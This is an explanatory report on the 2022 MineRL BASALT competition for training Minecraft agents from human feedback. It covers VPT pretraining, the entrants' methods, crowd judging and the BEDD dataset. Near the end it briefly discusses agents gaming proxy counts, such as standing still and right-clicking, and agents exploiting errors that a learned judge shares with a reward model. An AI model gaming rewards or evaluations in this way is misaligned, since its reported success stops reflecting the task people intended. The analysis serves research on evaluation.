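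*The MineRL BASALT Competition on Fine-tuning from Human Feedback*, a NeurIPS abstract by Milani and the other organisers, explains why they focused on fine-tuning. Large pretrained networks, known as foundation models, had become impressive, and people now needed ways to direct them to useful tasks, many of which are hard to specify in code. The four tasks stayed the same and teams could still use any method, but the organisers expected them to fine-tune the pretrained Minecraft model. The organisers knew of no earlier contest that had tested fine-tuning from human feedback on agents that take long series of actions. Researchers had mostly applied it to language models.

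### How OpenAI turned videos into training data

*Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI made its VPT network. A Minecraft video shows what happened on the screen, but behavioural cloning also needs the key presses and mouse movements that produced it. The researchers therefore trained a separate network to infer the missing actions.

Paid contractors played Minecraft while software recorded the screen and the controls. An inverse dynamics model, a network that infers the player's action at each moment of a video, was trained on 1,962 hours of these recordings. It uses frames from before and after each moment. If the view swings left between two frames, for example, the player must have moved the mouse left. This is much easier than the task of a policy, which must predict what the player will do next from earlier frames alone. On recordings kept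 out of training, the inverse dynamics model identified 90.6 percent of key presses correctly and accounted for 97 percent of the variation in mouse movements. A cloned policy would have needed about 100 times as much data to predict actions equally well.

The team then searched the web with phrases such as "minecraft survival for beginners" and found about 270,000 hours of video. Much of it showed the player's face, a channel logo or an unsuitable game mode. A classifier trained on 8,800 labelled images removed these parts and left about 70,000 hours. The inverse dynamics model supplied the actions for all of it, and the researchers trained the policy π by ordinary behavioural cloning. Training minimises

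−Σ log π(a_t | o_1, …, o_t)

where o_1 to o_t are the frames so far and a_t is the action that the inverse dynamics model inferred. The network has half a billion adjustable numbers, and training it took nine days on 720 graphics processors (GPUs).

In a later test with a smaller set of videos, the gains levelled off after about 100 hours of contractor recordings, which cost around $2,000. Recording 70,000 hours of play directly would have cost millions of dollars.

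VPT learned to chop down trees, turn the logs into planks and make a crafting table, which players need to make most tools. It could also swim, hunt animals and climb by jumping and placing blocks under itself. But it did some of these things far less often than a good player, averaging 0.19 crafting tables in an hour of play compared with the contractors' 5.44. It acted as a typical player might after the frames it had just seen. It had no way of receiving instructions, so entrants had to supply the goal themselves. Early attempts to steer it with captions had only a weak effect.

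Baker and colleagues fine-tuned VPT in two ways. After they trained it to imitate recordings of contractors building simple houses, the network made 213 times as many crafting tables as before and began to make stone tools. They also used reinforcement learning, with a reward for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe. The best agent made the pickaxe in 2.5 percent of its ten-minute attempts, compared with 12 percent for people. Its training took about 1.3 million attempts, or roughly 22 years of play. A network that started from random settings earned almost no reward. The training also penalized the agent for moving too far from its original policy. Without this penalty, progress stalled after 100,000 attempts, probably because the agent forgot skills such as making a pickaxe while it was still learning to chop wood.

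Shah suggested in his July 2021 newsletter that the many Minecraft videos on YouTube would allow a "GPT-3 for Minecraft" approach to BASALT. Under his proposal, one model would learn to predict the next video frame from earlier frames and the captions, and a policy would learn to take actions that lead to the predicted frames. Designers would then write a caption for each task, much as people write prompts for a language model. VPT also learns from YouTube videos, but it infers actions instead of predicting frames, and it lacks the captions that designers would have used to specify a task.

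OpenAI may have arrived at the idea independently. A commenter who had discussed it with people at OpenAI and MineRL thought this was more likely than those conversations having inspired the project. The dates fit, since the original members of the VPT team started before Shah's newsletter and had worked on the project for over a year when they published in June 2022. However, the two groups overlapped, as Brandon Houghton of OpenAI co-wrote the VPT paper and helped organise BASALT in both years.

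### A human interface and more demonstrations

VPT plays with a mouse and keyboard at 20 steps a second, and the contest adopted the same interface. This let teams use VPT directly, but it made learning from scratch much harder. To collect one log, a player standing in front of a tree has to hold the attack button for 60 steps. An agent that had a 50% chance of pressing it at each step would succeed about once in a billion billion tries.

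The building tasks also changed. To craft an item, an agent now had to open the inventory and move items with the mouse pointer. In 2021 it had received ready-made doors and stairs for the house, but MineRL's list for 2022 includes logs, sand and stone, but no doors, stairs or planks. The waterfall agent had one bucket instead of two. It received no item counts, so it could tell whether the bucket was full only from the picture.

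OpenAI helped provide over 600 hours of new demonstrations. *Behavioral Cloning via Search in Embedded Demonstration Dataset* (Malato, Hautamäki and colleagues, 2023) reports 5,466 recordings for the cave task alone, compared with 40 to 80 per task the year before. The new baseline was VPT fine-tuned on these recordings by behavioural cloning.

The limits on training stayed at four days of computation and ten hours of live human feedback for all four tasks. The organisers again deleted any file over 30 MB from a team's training code, and a team's own data could not exceed 30 MB in total. According to AIcrowd, the VPT models and the contest's demonstrations did not count towards this limit, because the training machine already had them. Teams could also use other public models available on 1 July 2022, provided they had not been trained on Minecraft. The 30 MB limit stopped teams from bringing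 in a better Minecraft model of their own or a large private set of recordings, but left room for labels, which take up little space. The organisers explicitly allowed handwritten rules for moving the player.

### Prizes and the introductory track

The three best teams received $7,000, $4,000 and $3,000. The organisers set aside $5,000 for research prizes and $1,000 for people who helped other participants. AIcrowd's *Welcome to NeurIPS 2022* lists results that could earn a low-scoring team a research prize, such as evidence that correcting an agent's behaviour does not help.

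Any team that reached human level on at least three of the four tasks would win a further 100,000 dollars, the Blue Sky award. An agent reached human level on a task if judges preferred its videos to human demonstrations at least half the time. Judging by the final scores, no team appears to have come close to human level on any task.

Milani and colleagues also added an introductory track, in which an agent had to make a diamond shovel. Its reward function was like the one in the MineRL Diamond contest, with 2,048 more points for the shovel. New entrants could use the track to learn how to submit an agent and see at once whether a change had helped. Each agent's score was its best of 20 attempts. One of the released VPT models found diamonds in about 20 percent of its attempts, so it had a 99 percent chance of finding them at least once in 20. The track was easy, as the organisers intended,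 and had no prizes for the top scores.

### Participation and scores

The contest attracted 446 people in 63 teams, up from 358 people in 37 teams. Submissions rose from 271 to 504, partly because of the introductory track, so the number for the four BASALT tasks may have grown much less. Messages on the MineRL chat server fell from 7,047 to 5,800 and new users from 955 to 731, although Milani and colleagues, who report these figures, write that activity there also reflected the increased interest.

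Crowd workers compared videos of the agents, and the organisers calculated normalised TrueSkill scores as before. This time they added two expert human players and a random agent to the comparison. The table leaves out six teams whose average scores were between Voggite's and KABasalt's.

| Player | Average | Waterfall | House | Cave | Animal pen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human 2 | 2.43 | 2.42 | 2.34 | 2.52 | 2.46 |
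| Human 1 | 2.17 | 1.94 | 2.28 | 1.94 | 2.52 |
| GoUp | 0.73 | 1.21 | 1.11 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| UniTeam | 0.13 | −0.10 | 0.04 | 0.56 | 0.02 |
| Voggite | 0.06 | 0.43 | −0.18 | 0.21 | −0.20 |
| Baseline | −0.32 | −0.23 | −0.42 | −0.43 | −0.19 |
| KAIROS | −0.36 | −0.32 | −0.36 | −0.35 | −0.41 |
| KABasalt | −0.38 | −0.23 | −0.31 | −0.57 | −0.41 |
| Random | −1.35 | −1.29 | −1.16 | −1.80 | −1.14 |

GoUp covered about 40 percent of the distance between the baseline and the average of the two humans, and UniTeam covered 17 percent. All the entries could now move around the world, and Milani and colleagues say that they differed mainly in whether they could place blocks and act coherently. VPT had largely solved walking, but the baseline was still much closer to the random agent than to a person.

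Some numbers in the retrospective are inconsistent. Its text gives GoUp's overall score as 2.09, but the team's four task scores add up to 2.91, which fits the average of 0.73, so the 2.09 is probably a mistake. The retrospective also counts 11 teams that scored higher than the baseline in 2022, but only eight of the 11 in its table did so by average score. As with the count for 2021, the organisers may have included every team in the final ranking. Finally, the normalised scores for a task should add up to zero, but each column of the full table adds up to between 1.5 and 1.9, presumably because the calculation included some weak agents that the table omits.

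### GoUp: detectors and building scripts

GoUp came from NetEase Fuxi AI Lab, part of a Chinese games company. The team noticed that in all four tasks the agent walks around, looks for something such as a cave or a building site, and then does the job there. GoUp used machine learning for walking and looking, and handwritten scripts for most of the rest.

For walking, the team fine-tuned VPT on the cave demonstrations. To recognise what the agent was looking for, it trained several networks on images that it had taken from the contest's recordings and labelled by hand:

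| What the network recognised | Labelled images |
|---|---|
| Caves and holes | 10,000 |
| Animals | 4,000 |
| Flat ground | 10,000, half of them positive |
| Mountain tops | 1,750, of which 250 positive |

The networks for caves and animals were object detectors, which mark where objects are in an image. The 2021 KAIROS agent had classified whole images, so it could detect that a sheep was in view but not locate it. The networks for flat ground and mountain tops still classified the whole image. As in KAIROS's 2021 entry, a state machine switched control between parts of the system.

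In the animal pen task, for example, VPT walks the agent through the village until the classifier classifies the ground as flat. A script then verifies this by making the agent perform some actions and checking how the picture changes. If the ground isn't flat, the agent digs or places blocks to level it, and if that fails, it walks on to find another site. Once it has a site, it can build the pen. The animal detector identifies the kinds of animals nearby and their locations.

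For the house, the team wrote separate scripts for pillars, walls and doors. The program identified the stage of construction from the image and ran the matching script. It also corrected the agent's heading with the Hough transform, a standard method for finding straight lines in an image. The edges of Minecraft blocks are straight, so their angles on the screen reveal small errors in the heading. An agent that faces a few degrees to one side can put a block in the wrong place, and the blocks that follow may then be wrong too.

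These checks probably explain much of GoUp's advantage on the house task, where it scored 1.11, more than a point above any other team. The 2021 KAIROS agent, which replayed a person's key presses without checking the result, did about as badly as the rest. GoUp's score is also stronger evidence than the 2021 results against Shah's prediction that handwritten behaviour would fall short, because the most heavily scripted entry made the most progress on the task the organisers had meant to be hardest. As with KAIROS, though, the scripts depended on trained networks to find a place to work, and it is unclear how many hours the team spent on them.

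GoUp was less impressive at finding caves. It had labelled 10,000 images for this purpose, yet UniTeam did better without a cave detector.

### UniTeam: copying the most similar recording

UniTeam's members came from the University of Eastern Finland, Bielefeld University and the Indian Institute of Technology. *Behavioral Cloning via Search in Video PreTraining Latent Space* (Malato, Leopold and colleagues, 2022) treats each task as a search through the demonstrations for a moment that resembles the agent's present situation. The team did not fine-tune VPT.

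VPT first compresses each frame into 1,024 numbers. It combines these with its memory of the previous 128 frames, about six seconds of play, and produces another list of 1,024 numbers from which it predicts the next action. UniTeam used this second list, called an embedding, to summarize the situation. Before the contest agent played, the team stored the embeddings of many recorded moments together with the actions the players took next.

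During play, VPT computes an embedding x of the current situation, and the program looks for the stored embedding y with the smallest L1 distance:

d(x, y) = Σ |x_i − y_i|

In a simplified example where embeddings have only three numbers, the agent's is (0.2, 0.5, 0.1). A recorded moment at (0.3, 0.4, 0.1) has a distance of 0.2, and one at (0.6, 0.5, 0.0) has a distance of 0.5, so the program picks the first. The agent then copies the recorded player's actions step by step. After each step, the program compares the new situation with the next moment of the recording. It searches again when the distance exceeds 0.35 or after 128 steps on the same recording. At the start of an attempt, the agent stands still for one second so that VPT has some frames to work with.

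If the agent walks into a tree while the recorded player walked on through open ground, the two pictures soon differ and the program looks for another recording. The agent can therefore detect that its actions are having no effect, which the 2021 KAIROS agent could not do when its map drifted. Malato and colleagues report that a search caused by such a divergence reduced the distance from about 0.37 to 0.17 on average. This confirms that the program found closer matches, as designed, but not that the copied actions were right.

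UniTeam scored only −0.10 on the waterfall task, slightly above the baseline, although copying should help with rare actions such as pouring. A recording of a player at a cliff contains the whole sequence of choosing the bucket, aiming and pouring, but the copied mouse movements may have pointed the bucket at the wrong block when the agent stood in a slightly different place. UniTeam had the best score of any team on the cave task, where the agent mostly has to explore and small errors matter less.

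The method also assumes that the recorded players always did the right thing, and the embedding covers too short a time to show how much of the task the agent has completed. The team's 2023 paper suggests that VPT's embeddings depend heavily on what things look like. An agent facing an empty meadow might therefore copy a player who was about to build a pen or one who had already finished. The team also retested the method in that paper, using different rules and an automatic measure of success.

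### Voggite: rare actions and a trigger

Shu Ishida built Voggite at Oxford with guidance from João Henriques. *Spatial Reasoning and Planning for Deep Embodied Agents* (Ishida, 2024) describes it as an improved version of the behavioural cloning baseline.

Running all of VPT on every recorded frame is slow, and each training run would have to repeat the work. Ishida ran VPT on the frames once, stored the embeddings, and trained only a small network that turns an embedding into an action. This made experiments faster and let him shuffle the training examples, since VPT no longer had to process the frames in order.

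He then gave rare actions more weight, by dividing the penalty for each prediction by how common the recorded action was. The effect is easy to calculate. Let p(a) be the probability that a player takes action a in some situation, and f(a) the share of all recorded steps with that action. A perfectly trained policy would then choose a with probability

q(a) = (p(a) / f(a)) / Σ (p(b) / f(b))

where the sum runs over all actions b. Suppose players pour water on three of every 6,000 steps, so f is 1/2,000, and count everything else as a single action. At a good cliff edge, where players pour on one step in 50, ordinary cloning gives pouring a probability of 2 percent and the weighted version gives it 98 percent. The weighting also has a cost. In a poor spot where players pour on only one step in 5,000, the weighted policy would still pour with a probability of 29 percent at every step, and so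 almost immediately. A softer weighting would reduce both effects.

Voggite also changed its behaviour after a "trigger", the first time it used an item. On the waterfall task, the trigger was pouring the bucket. The agent then had to retreat down the mountain, so the program turned it 180 degrees, moved it backwards for five seconds and ended the attempt. On the two building tasks, the trigger made the agent less likely to walk and more likely to place blocks. The cave task had no trigger.

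The trigger is a small memory that stores one fact for the rest of the attempt, that the agent has started building or has poured the water. The 2021 baseline had no memory, and VPT's memory of recent frames is too short to retain this fact for long. Ishida first tried to find the stages of a task automatically by grouping similar frames. He gave this up partly because a group depended only on what the agent could see at that moment, which often doesn't reveal the stage. He would have preferred an agent that learned its own triggers, but wrote them by hand because the deadline was close.

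Ishida concludes that acting in stages is essential for coherent behaviour in such tasks, but the scores only partly support this. Voggite beat the baseline by 0.66 on the waterfall task and by 0.64 on the cave task, where it had no trigger, so the improvement there must have come from the training. On the animal pen task, the trigger brought no visible gain.

### KABasalt: a reward model on top of VPT

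KABasalt, a team from Karlsruhe, planned to train its agent with human feedback, as the contest's title suggested. Training would begin with imitation and with preferences derived from the demonstrations. People would then compare the agent's attempts, a reward model would learn from their answers, and reinforcement learning would improve the policy against that model. The team planned to build both the policy and the reward model on VPT, so that the reward model would start with some ability to recognise things in Minecraft.

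KABasalt used the imitation library, a collection of methods for learning from people, and Stable-Baselines3, a collection of reinforcement learning methods. Neither could use VPT directly, so the team wrote code that turned it into the kinds of policy and reward model they require. Milani and colleagues describe connecting VPT to these libraries as the team's main contribution. They say the team "aimed for" a reward model and was still developing the solution afterwards, and they don't report how much preference training the submitted agent had received.

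### KAIROS: demonstrations and comparisons in one function

KAIROS, the winner of 2021, dropped its scripts and entered a new method, Preference-Based IQ-Learning (PIQL). PIQL builds on IQ-Learn, the method Obsidian used the year before, in which a single function Q gives both the policy and the reward.

Demonstrations alone cannot say which of the agent's own mistakes is worse. PIQL therefore adds human comparisons during training:

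1. The agent plays the game with its current policy and saves videos of its attempts.
2. People watch pairs of these videos and choose the better one.
3. A reward model, attached to VPT as an extra output, learns from their choices with the formula that Christiano and colleagues used. Its output is a reward r̂(s, a).
4. Q learns from the demonstrations, the agent's own play and this reward.
5. The policy shifts towards actions with a higher Q.

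In a standard form of reinforcement learning, the part of step 4 that uses the learned reward would reduce the squared error

(Q(s, a) − γV(s′) − r̂(s, a))²

Q(s, a) − γV(s′), where V(s′) is the value of the next situation, is the same reward that IQ-Learn infers from demonstrations. Imitation therefore raises the reward of the players' actions, while the comparisons move the reward of any action, including the agent's mistakes, towards people's stated preferences.

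Two penalties keep the policy from changing too quickly. One rises when the policy predicts the demonstrators' actions badly, and the other when it differs too much from the previous round's policy. Baker and colleagues had needed a similar penalty when they trained VPT with a reward. The large number of possible actions was another difficulty. VPT chooses among 8,641 key combinations and 121 mouse movements, over a million actions in total and far more than the simplified controls of 2021 allowed.

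### Why learning from preferences did not help

KAIROS and KABasalt averaged −0.36 and −0.38, below the baseline's −0.32. These gaps are small, and KAIROS beat the baseline on caves and houses but lost on waterfalls and pens, so both teams seem to have done about as well as plain imitation. They started from the same pretrained network and demonstrations as the baseline, and the methods they added brought no visible benefit.

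One possible reason is that the teams had too little computation. The organisers retrained the finalists' agents on one NVIDIA Tesla K80, the same type of GPU as in 2021, although the network was now far larger. If a team divided the four days equally, it had one day for each task. One copy of the game running at normal speed allows 288 five-minute attempts in a day. Even by running the game faster or running several copies, a team would fall far short of the 1.3 million attempts that Baker and colleagues used for the diamond pickaxe. Baker and colleagues also had an exact reward, whereas KAIROS and KABasalt had to learn theirs. Milani and colleagues later wrote that VPT is difficult to fine-tune on new tasks because of its size.

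The winning methods avoided this problem. UniTeam only had to run VPT over the recordings, Voggite trained a small network on stored embeddings, and GoUp trained image detectors, which can be done without playing the game. The four-day limit applied to every team but hurt reinforcement learning most.

Human time was also limited. Ten hours split across four tasks is two and a half hours each, which allows at most 150 comparisons per task if a judge watches two 30-second clips one after the other. Shorter clips would allow more comparisons, but they would often show only walking. A judge's choice between two clips also doesn't identify what made one better, whereas a label such as "flat ground" gives a network a specific feature to detect.

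Unfinished engineering is a good explanation for KABasalt's result, since the team spent much of its effort on incompatible software. NotYourRL had also run out of time for its reward model in 2021. The difficulty of finishing may itself count against the approach in a contest of a few months, because a policy, a reward model, a system for collecting judgments and reinforcement learning must all work together. But these unfinished attempts are little evidence of how well the method would work once built.

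The method could also have a weakness on these tasks. If an agent never pours water, people can only compare attempts without a waterfall, so the agent cannot learn from their answers that pouring is good. Freire and colleagues had seen a similar failure in their small test tasks. Imitation and pretraining should help by making the agent pour at least occasionally, which is partly why PIQL combines comparisons with demonstrations.

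The contest results don't show which of these explanations is right. IQ-Learn had come second in 2021, so a version with a better starting network and more feedback might have done well, but the interface, the actions and the size of the network had changed. A useful test would be to train PIQL with and without the comparisons, then repeat both runs with ten or a hundred times as much compute. If comparisons helped only in the larger runs, the limits of the contest would explain the result. On the 2022 evidence, limited compute and unfinished software seem the more likely causes, and the results are a poor basis for rejecting preference learning in general.

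### Rewarding the intended research

Five outside advisers each awarded a $1,000 research prize to one team after reading a description of its approach and watching a video. Two chose UniTeam, two chose KABasalt and one chose KAIROS. The advisers could look at the scores but generally preferred elegant and ambitious ideas, even when these had scored badly.

Milani and colleagues discuss this as a conflict between the intent of a contest and its metric. They wanted teams to develop ways of fine-tuning a model from human feedback, but the ranking depended on the quality of the agents' videos, whatever method produced them. GoUp won largely with scripts and image detectors. UniTeam came second without fine-tuning anything, and none of the top three learned from comparisons. The rules allowed all of this. The organisers had run into a mild form of the problem that BASALT was about, because their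 score measured how well agents did the tasks and they cared about which methods the teams used.

Strict rules on methods would be one remedy. The earlier MineRL Diamond contests had such rules, but the organisers then had to check every entry and keep explaining what was allowed. A ban would also have conflicted with BASALT's aim, which was to find out whether learning from people beats the alternatives when designers can use any method. Research prizes let the organisers allow any method and still reward the work they wanted to see. The incentive was weak, though, because first place paid 7,000 dollars and an adviser's vote 1,000, so a team that cared about money had good reason to write scripts.

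Milani and colleagues recommend that future contests supply more varied baselines, so that teams have working examples of the methods the organisers hope to see. In 2022 the only trained baseline for the four tasks was behavioural cloning. A team that wanted to improve on imitation could start from working code, but KABasalt first had to connect VPT to the learning libraries.

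## What 3,049 human comparisons showed, and the benchmark made from them in 2023

In 2022, 65 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where workers do small online jobs for a fixed price, judged the entries and put GoUp first. They replaced the few contractors who had judged the 2021 entries. The larger pool made the judging easier to scale, but the organisers now had to make sure that workers paid per job watched the videos with some care.

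Workers needed at least 10,000 completed jobs and an acceptance rate of at least 99 percent. They then took a short multiple-choice quiz on Minecraft, with questions such as which creatures can hurt a player and which items a player can eat. To pass, they had to get 65 percent of the checkboxes right. Someone who ticked boxes at random would get about half right, so the quiz probably kept out people who had never played but did not select experts.

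A judge saw the task description, some examples of good attempts, and two videos recorded in the same world. The judge answered questions about details of the two attempts, then chose the better player or called a draw, and had to explain the decision in at least 100 characters. One judge preferred the right-hand player because it built a house, but noted that it had used the wrong type of block.

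Milani and colleagues checked the judges' written justifications by hand and removed 417 answers, about 12 percent of the total, for faults such as duplicated or irrelevant text. That left 3,049 comparisons, which had taken the judges 273 hours. The organisers found the justifications so useful for spotting careless work that they recommend them for any contest with human judges.

The organisers paid judges $3.75 per comparison, which gave them a reason to hurry. They expected each comparison to take 15 minutes, a rate of $15 an hour. According to Milani and colleagues, judges needed only about five minutes on average, so they earned almost $44 an hour. House comparisons took just over six minutes, although a single attempt could last twelve. Judges could skip ahead and probably did not watch many of the long videos in full, so they may have missed damage to the village. Some comparisons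 may also have been short because agents finished early or judges played both videos at once.

The organisers describe the pool of workers as diverse because no worker gave more than 10 percent of the answers. But about ten workers gave more than 100 each, so together they supplied at least a third of the total.

### Why there were fewer draws

| Task | Comparisons | Draws | Draw rate | Comparisons with a winner |
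|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a cave | 722 | 201 | 28% | 521 |
| Make a waterfall | 682 | 210 | 31% | 472 |
| Pen up animals | 914 | 404 | 44% | 510 |
| Build a house | 731 | 320 | 44% | 411 |

In 2021, judges declared 80 percent of matches draws. In 2022, the organisers collected extra comparisons for the two building tasks because draws were more common in those tasks. The animal pen task took 914 comparisons to produce about as many winners as the cave task produced from 722.

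The agents had improved since 2021, which should make draws rarer, because judges can more easily separate two agents when at least one of them achieves something. But the organisers had also replaced the judges and made them write 100 characters explaining each verdict, so choosing "draw" saved little effort. They also discarded poor answers, which may have included many careless draws. Milani and colleagues acknowledge that the new judges might account for the difference.

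The pool of players had also changed, because in 2022 it included two skilled humans and an agent that acted at random. A match between a human and a typical entry is rarely close, so adding these players would have lowered the draw rate even with the same entries and judges.

All these changes happened together, so the two rates cannot show how much each one contributed. The organisers could have found out by giving some of the 2021 videos to the 2022 judges. If the new judges had also called 80 percent of those matches draws, the change of judges could not have caused the drop.

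Differences between the 2022 tasks are easier to interpret because the same pool of judges worked on all four. The judges declared draws more often on pens and houses, which suggests that the players' attempts at these tasks were harder to tell apart.

### What the judges said about each attempt

The form asked yes-or-no questions about each player and comparative questions about the pair. Judges could also answer "draw" or "not applicable" to the comparative questions.

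| Task | Yes-or-no questions | Comparative questions |
|---|---|---|
| Find a cave | Did it find and enter a cave? | Speed, efficient movement, search of unknown areas, reaching likely areas, noticing caves, realising it was in one, human-likeness |
| Make a waterfall | Did it make a waterfall? Did it end while looking at one that a player had made? | Efficient movement, location, picture, human-likeness |
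| Pen up animals | Did it harm the village? Is the pen closed, next to a house and fitted with a gate? Does it hold at least two animals of the same type, and only one type? | Location, search for animals, penning them, human-likeness |
| Build a house | Did it harm the village? | Location, resemblance to a house, avoiding stray blocks, choice of blocks, match with the village's style, looks, human-likeness |

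The judges gave 27,905 answers, including the overall verdicts. Milani and colleagues analyse six players in detail: GoUp, UniTeam, the baseline, the random agent and the two humans, who were among the organisers. They plot the answers as bar charts without printing the values. No learned agent did better than the humans on any question.

GoUp made waterfalls about as often as the human players did. It did much worse on the other questions, including those about the location and the picture. This fits its design, since its image networks could find a high place to pour water but none assessed whether the view was attractive.

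GoUp would therefore have scored nearly as well as a human on a benchmark that recorded only whether the agent had made a waterfall. In their overall verdicts, the judges placed it lower, about 60 percent of the way from the baseline to the average of the two humans. Their detailed answers help explain the remaining gap. Milani and colleagues contrast this approach with MineDojo, a larger Minecraft benchmark released in 2022, which classifies each attempt only as a success or a failure.

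On the cave task, GoUp was reasonably good at searching and at reaching areas likely to have caves, but it often failed to find one. A test that recorded only whether it found a cave would have made it look worse than it was. Milani and colleagues suspect its cave detector was at fault. If they are right, the team should improve the detector rather than the walking policy. The team could not have learned this from the success rate alone. UniTeam did better on this task without a detector, which fits their suspicion.

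An agent can avoid harming the village by doing nothing, so scores on that question have to be read differently from the others. Milani and colleagues advise researchers to use the random agent as a check on their judges. It should do badly on every question except the one about harm. If judges rate it highly for choosing a location or matching the local style, they have probably been careless or misunderstood the question.

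The comparative answers also depend partly on whether an agent completed the task. Judges were told on the form to choose "draw" for the location and the picture when neither player had produced a waterfall. An agent that rarely makes a waterfall will therefore lose on the picture against one that often does, however well it aims the camera. GoUp did make waterfalls, so its low score on the picture is more informative.

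Judges may also have let their general opinion of a player influence every answer. This is most likely for questions with no definite standard, such as which player seemed more human. Milani and colleagues note that seeming human could mean playing like a beginner or like an expert, and that it could also mean behaving as though controlled by a person or as though embodied in the real world.

The number of comparisons also limits the charts' precision. Only 394 comparisons were between two of the six players. If the charts use only these, each player has about 33 comparisons per task. A rate near one half then has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, so small differences between the bars are weak evidence.

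### The recordings in BEDD

In 2023 the organisers released BEDD, the BASALT Evaluation and Demonstrations Dataset, which includes the comparisons, the videos, the demonstrations from the contest and the software for running new evaluations. It contains 13,928 demonstration videos, or 361 hours of play. At 20 steps per second, that makes 26 million pairs of a screen image and the player's action.

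| Task | Videos | Complete attempts | Hours | Average length | Ended by the player |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a cave | 5,466 | 5,466 | 91 | 1 min 0 s | 93% |
| Make a waterfall | 4,230 | 4,176 | 97 | 1 min 24 s | 98% |
| Pen up animals | 2,833 | 2,708 | 89 | 1 min 59 s | 95% |
| Build a house | 1,399 | 778 | 85 | 6 min 31 s | 92% |

Videos outnumber attempts because the recording software started a new file every five minutes. Twenty contractors, who earned $20 an hour, made up most of the players.

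Milani and colleagues report that 95 percent of the attempts succeeded, but they count an attempt as a success whenever the player ended it manually instead of dying or running out of time, and nobody judged the waterfalls or houses. One cave recording counts as a success even though the player ended it in under two seconds, probably by accident. In 67 others, the player found a cave but went to look for more instead of ending the attempt. These presumably count as failures, although the player did the difficult part of the task, and they would make up about a sixth of all failures on the cave task.

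The organisers believe that such oddities affect less than 1 percent of the data, but they did not check every recording. Their estimate covers the outliers they noticed, which would not include a dull waterfall or a house in the wrong style. A method like UniTeam's assumes that the recorded player did the right thing, so it depends on the quality of those ordinary recordings.

The organisers also looked for simple numbers that could warn researchers when training is going wrong. An agent that never presses a movement key is unlikely to find a cave, and one that never clicks the right mouse button cannot have placed any blocks. People right-clicked about 180 times per house. Milani and colleagues warn against training an agent to maximise such counts, because it could easily exploit them, for instance by standing still and right-clicking.

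BEDD's total of 361 hours conflicts with the 2022 contest report, in which Milani and colleagues write that they released over 600 hours of demonstrations. They probably wrote hours where they meant gigabytes. The BEDD recordings take up 651 gigabytes, and Baker and colleagues describe the contest data in VPT's code repository as around 150 gigabytes per task. The organisers are unlikely to have removed 240 hours before releasing the data as BEDD, because they state that they did not clean it, and the 5,466 cave recordings match the number that UniTeam's members reported.

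### Rules for a fair comparison

Researchers had claimed to solve MineRL's older diamond task after giving their agents the game's internal data, narrowing the choice of actions or making the game easier. Milani and colleagues wanted to prevent this on the BASALT tasks, so they set five rules:

1. The agent may use only the images that the four tasks provide.
2. Researchers may not modify the tasks.
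3. They may simplify the agent's actions if they do the same for every method they compare.
4. They should rate agents with TrueSkill on a published list of test seeds.
5. People must carry out the final evaluation.

The first rule is looser than the 2021 contest's, which barred entrants from using the simulator's internal data even for training. The new rules let researchers read that data "for developing purposes", as long as the finished agent receives only images. If development includes training, a researcher could now check the game's data for whether the player is in a cave and use that as a reward. The task would then test whether an agent can recognise caves in images, but not whether people can communicate the goal without a reward function.

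The list has eleven seeds per task. Fixed seeds let a new agent start in the same places as earlier ones, so judges can compare their videos directly. But anyone can explore these worlds in advance, and an agent could memorise the way to a cave, so researchers have to avoid training on them. Milani and colleagues also acknowledge that people with access to all the data and code may tune their methods to these particular tasks and mistake the result for general progress.

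BEDD adds the diamond shovel task from the 2022 introductory track. This task has a reward function, so researchers can use it to test their code quickly before they pay for human judges.

### Adding a new agent to the old comparisons

BEDD covers 17 players: the two humans, the random agent, the baseline and 13 teams, two more than in the contest's published table. A researcher with a new agent can record it playing on the test seeds, have people compare the videos with those of the 17 players, and calculate ratings from the old and new comparisons together.

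The organisers spent $14,849 on the 2022 judging, and each player took part in about 360 comparisons across the four tasks. At $3.75 per comparison, the same number for one new agent would cost about $1,350, compared with about $12,000 for comparing all 18 players again.

The weakness is that new judges make all the comparisons involving the new agent, while the 2022 judges made all the others. If the two groups judge differently, the calculation attributes the difference to the agent.

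Suppose the old judges would call a draw in 37 percent of matches between equally skilled players, the new judges would do so in 80 percent, and a new agent is 5 TrueSkill points better than its opponent. With the default amount of noise, the old judges would prefer the agent in 64 percent of matches. The new judges would prefer it in only 33 percent, because they would call most of the rest draws. If the researcher leaves TrueSkill set to the old judges' draw rate, it would estimate the agent's lead from the new verdicts at about 2.5 points, half the true lead. The same error would help a bad agent, because the extra draws would raise its rating towards those of better opponents.

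More comparisons from the new judges would not correct this. TrueSkill models all verdicts as coming from the same process, so more comparisons would lower the uncertainty it reports and make the wrong estimate look more reliable.

A researcher can measure the difference by having the new judges repeat some of the old comparisons. This reduces the saving, but it would show whether the new judges call more draws or prefer different players. The organisers also published the quiz, the forms and the evaluation software, so others can recruit and instruct judges in much the same way. When a researcher compares their own method with one or two rivals, the safest option is to have the same new judges compare all of them.

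### The proposal for automatic judges

Even with these savings, human judging remained too slow for everyday development, so Milani and colleagues proposed that researchers use the comparisons to train networks that predict which of two videos a person would prefer. These networks could give quick feedback on each version of an agent, while people would still do the final evaluation.

The proposal sits awkwardly with the premise that no program could score these tasks, since a good automatic judge would do exactly that.

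The conflict is partly a matter of wording. BASALT's argument was about hand-written rewards, while an automatic judge would learn from human opinions, as a reward model does. Training an agent with such a judge would be learning from human feedback, which the contest was meant to encourage. Milani and colleagues suggest using the same comparisons to train reward models.

The more serious problem arises if a researcher trains an agent with one network that learned from these comparisons and evaluates it with another. The two networks are likely to share mistakes. If both overrate tall waterfalls, for example, the agent will learn to make them tall and the second network will score them too highly. The rule that people make the final evaluation guards against this if researchers follow it. But a researcher who first uses the automatic judge to choose among a hundred versions of an agent may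 still pick the one that benefits most from the judge's mistakes.

There is also little data for training a judge. Only 1,914 of the comparisons have a winner, or roughly 400 to 500 per task, and each compares videos that can last several minutes. A network could reach high accuracy just by recognising the two human players, who nearly always win. NotYourRL's reward model may have had the same weakness in 2021. A fair test would leave several agents out of the training data and then check whether the judge ranks them as people did.

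The written justifications might help, because they give reasons as well as a choice. In a later presentation of BEDD, Milani and colleagues emphasise their use in systems that combine video and text. A simple analysis of their tone, however, barely distinguished the baseline from the random agent. A program that classified texts as positive, neutral or negative rated 65 percent of the justifications for the baseline's matches as positive, and 63 percent for the random agent's. The judges' verdicts had put these two agents a full point apart in the normalised scores, so an automatic judge would have to use what the judges wrote about the attempts.

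## Later agents on the BASALT tasks and how they were judged

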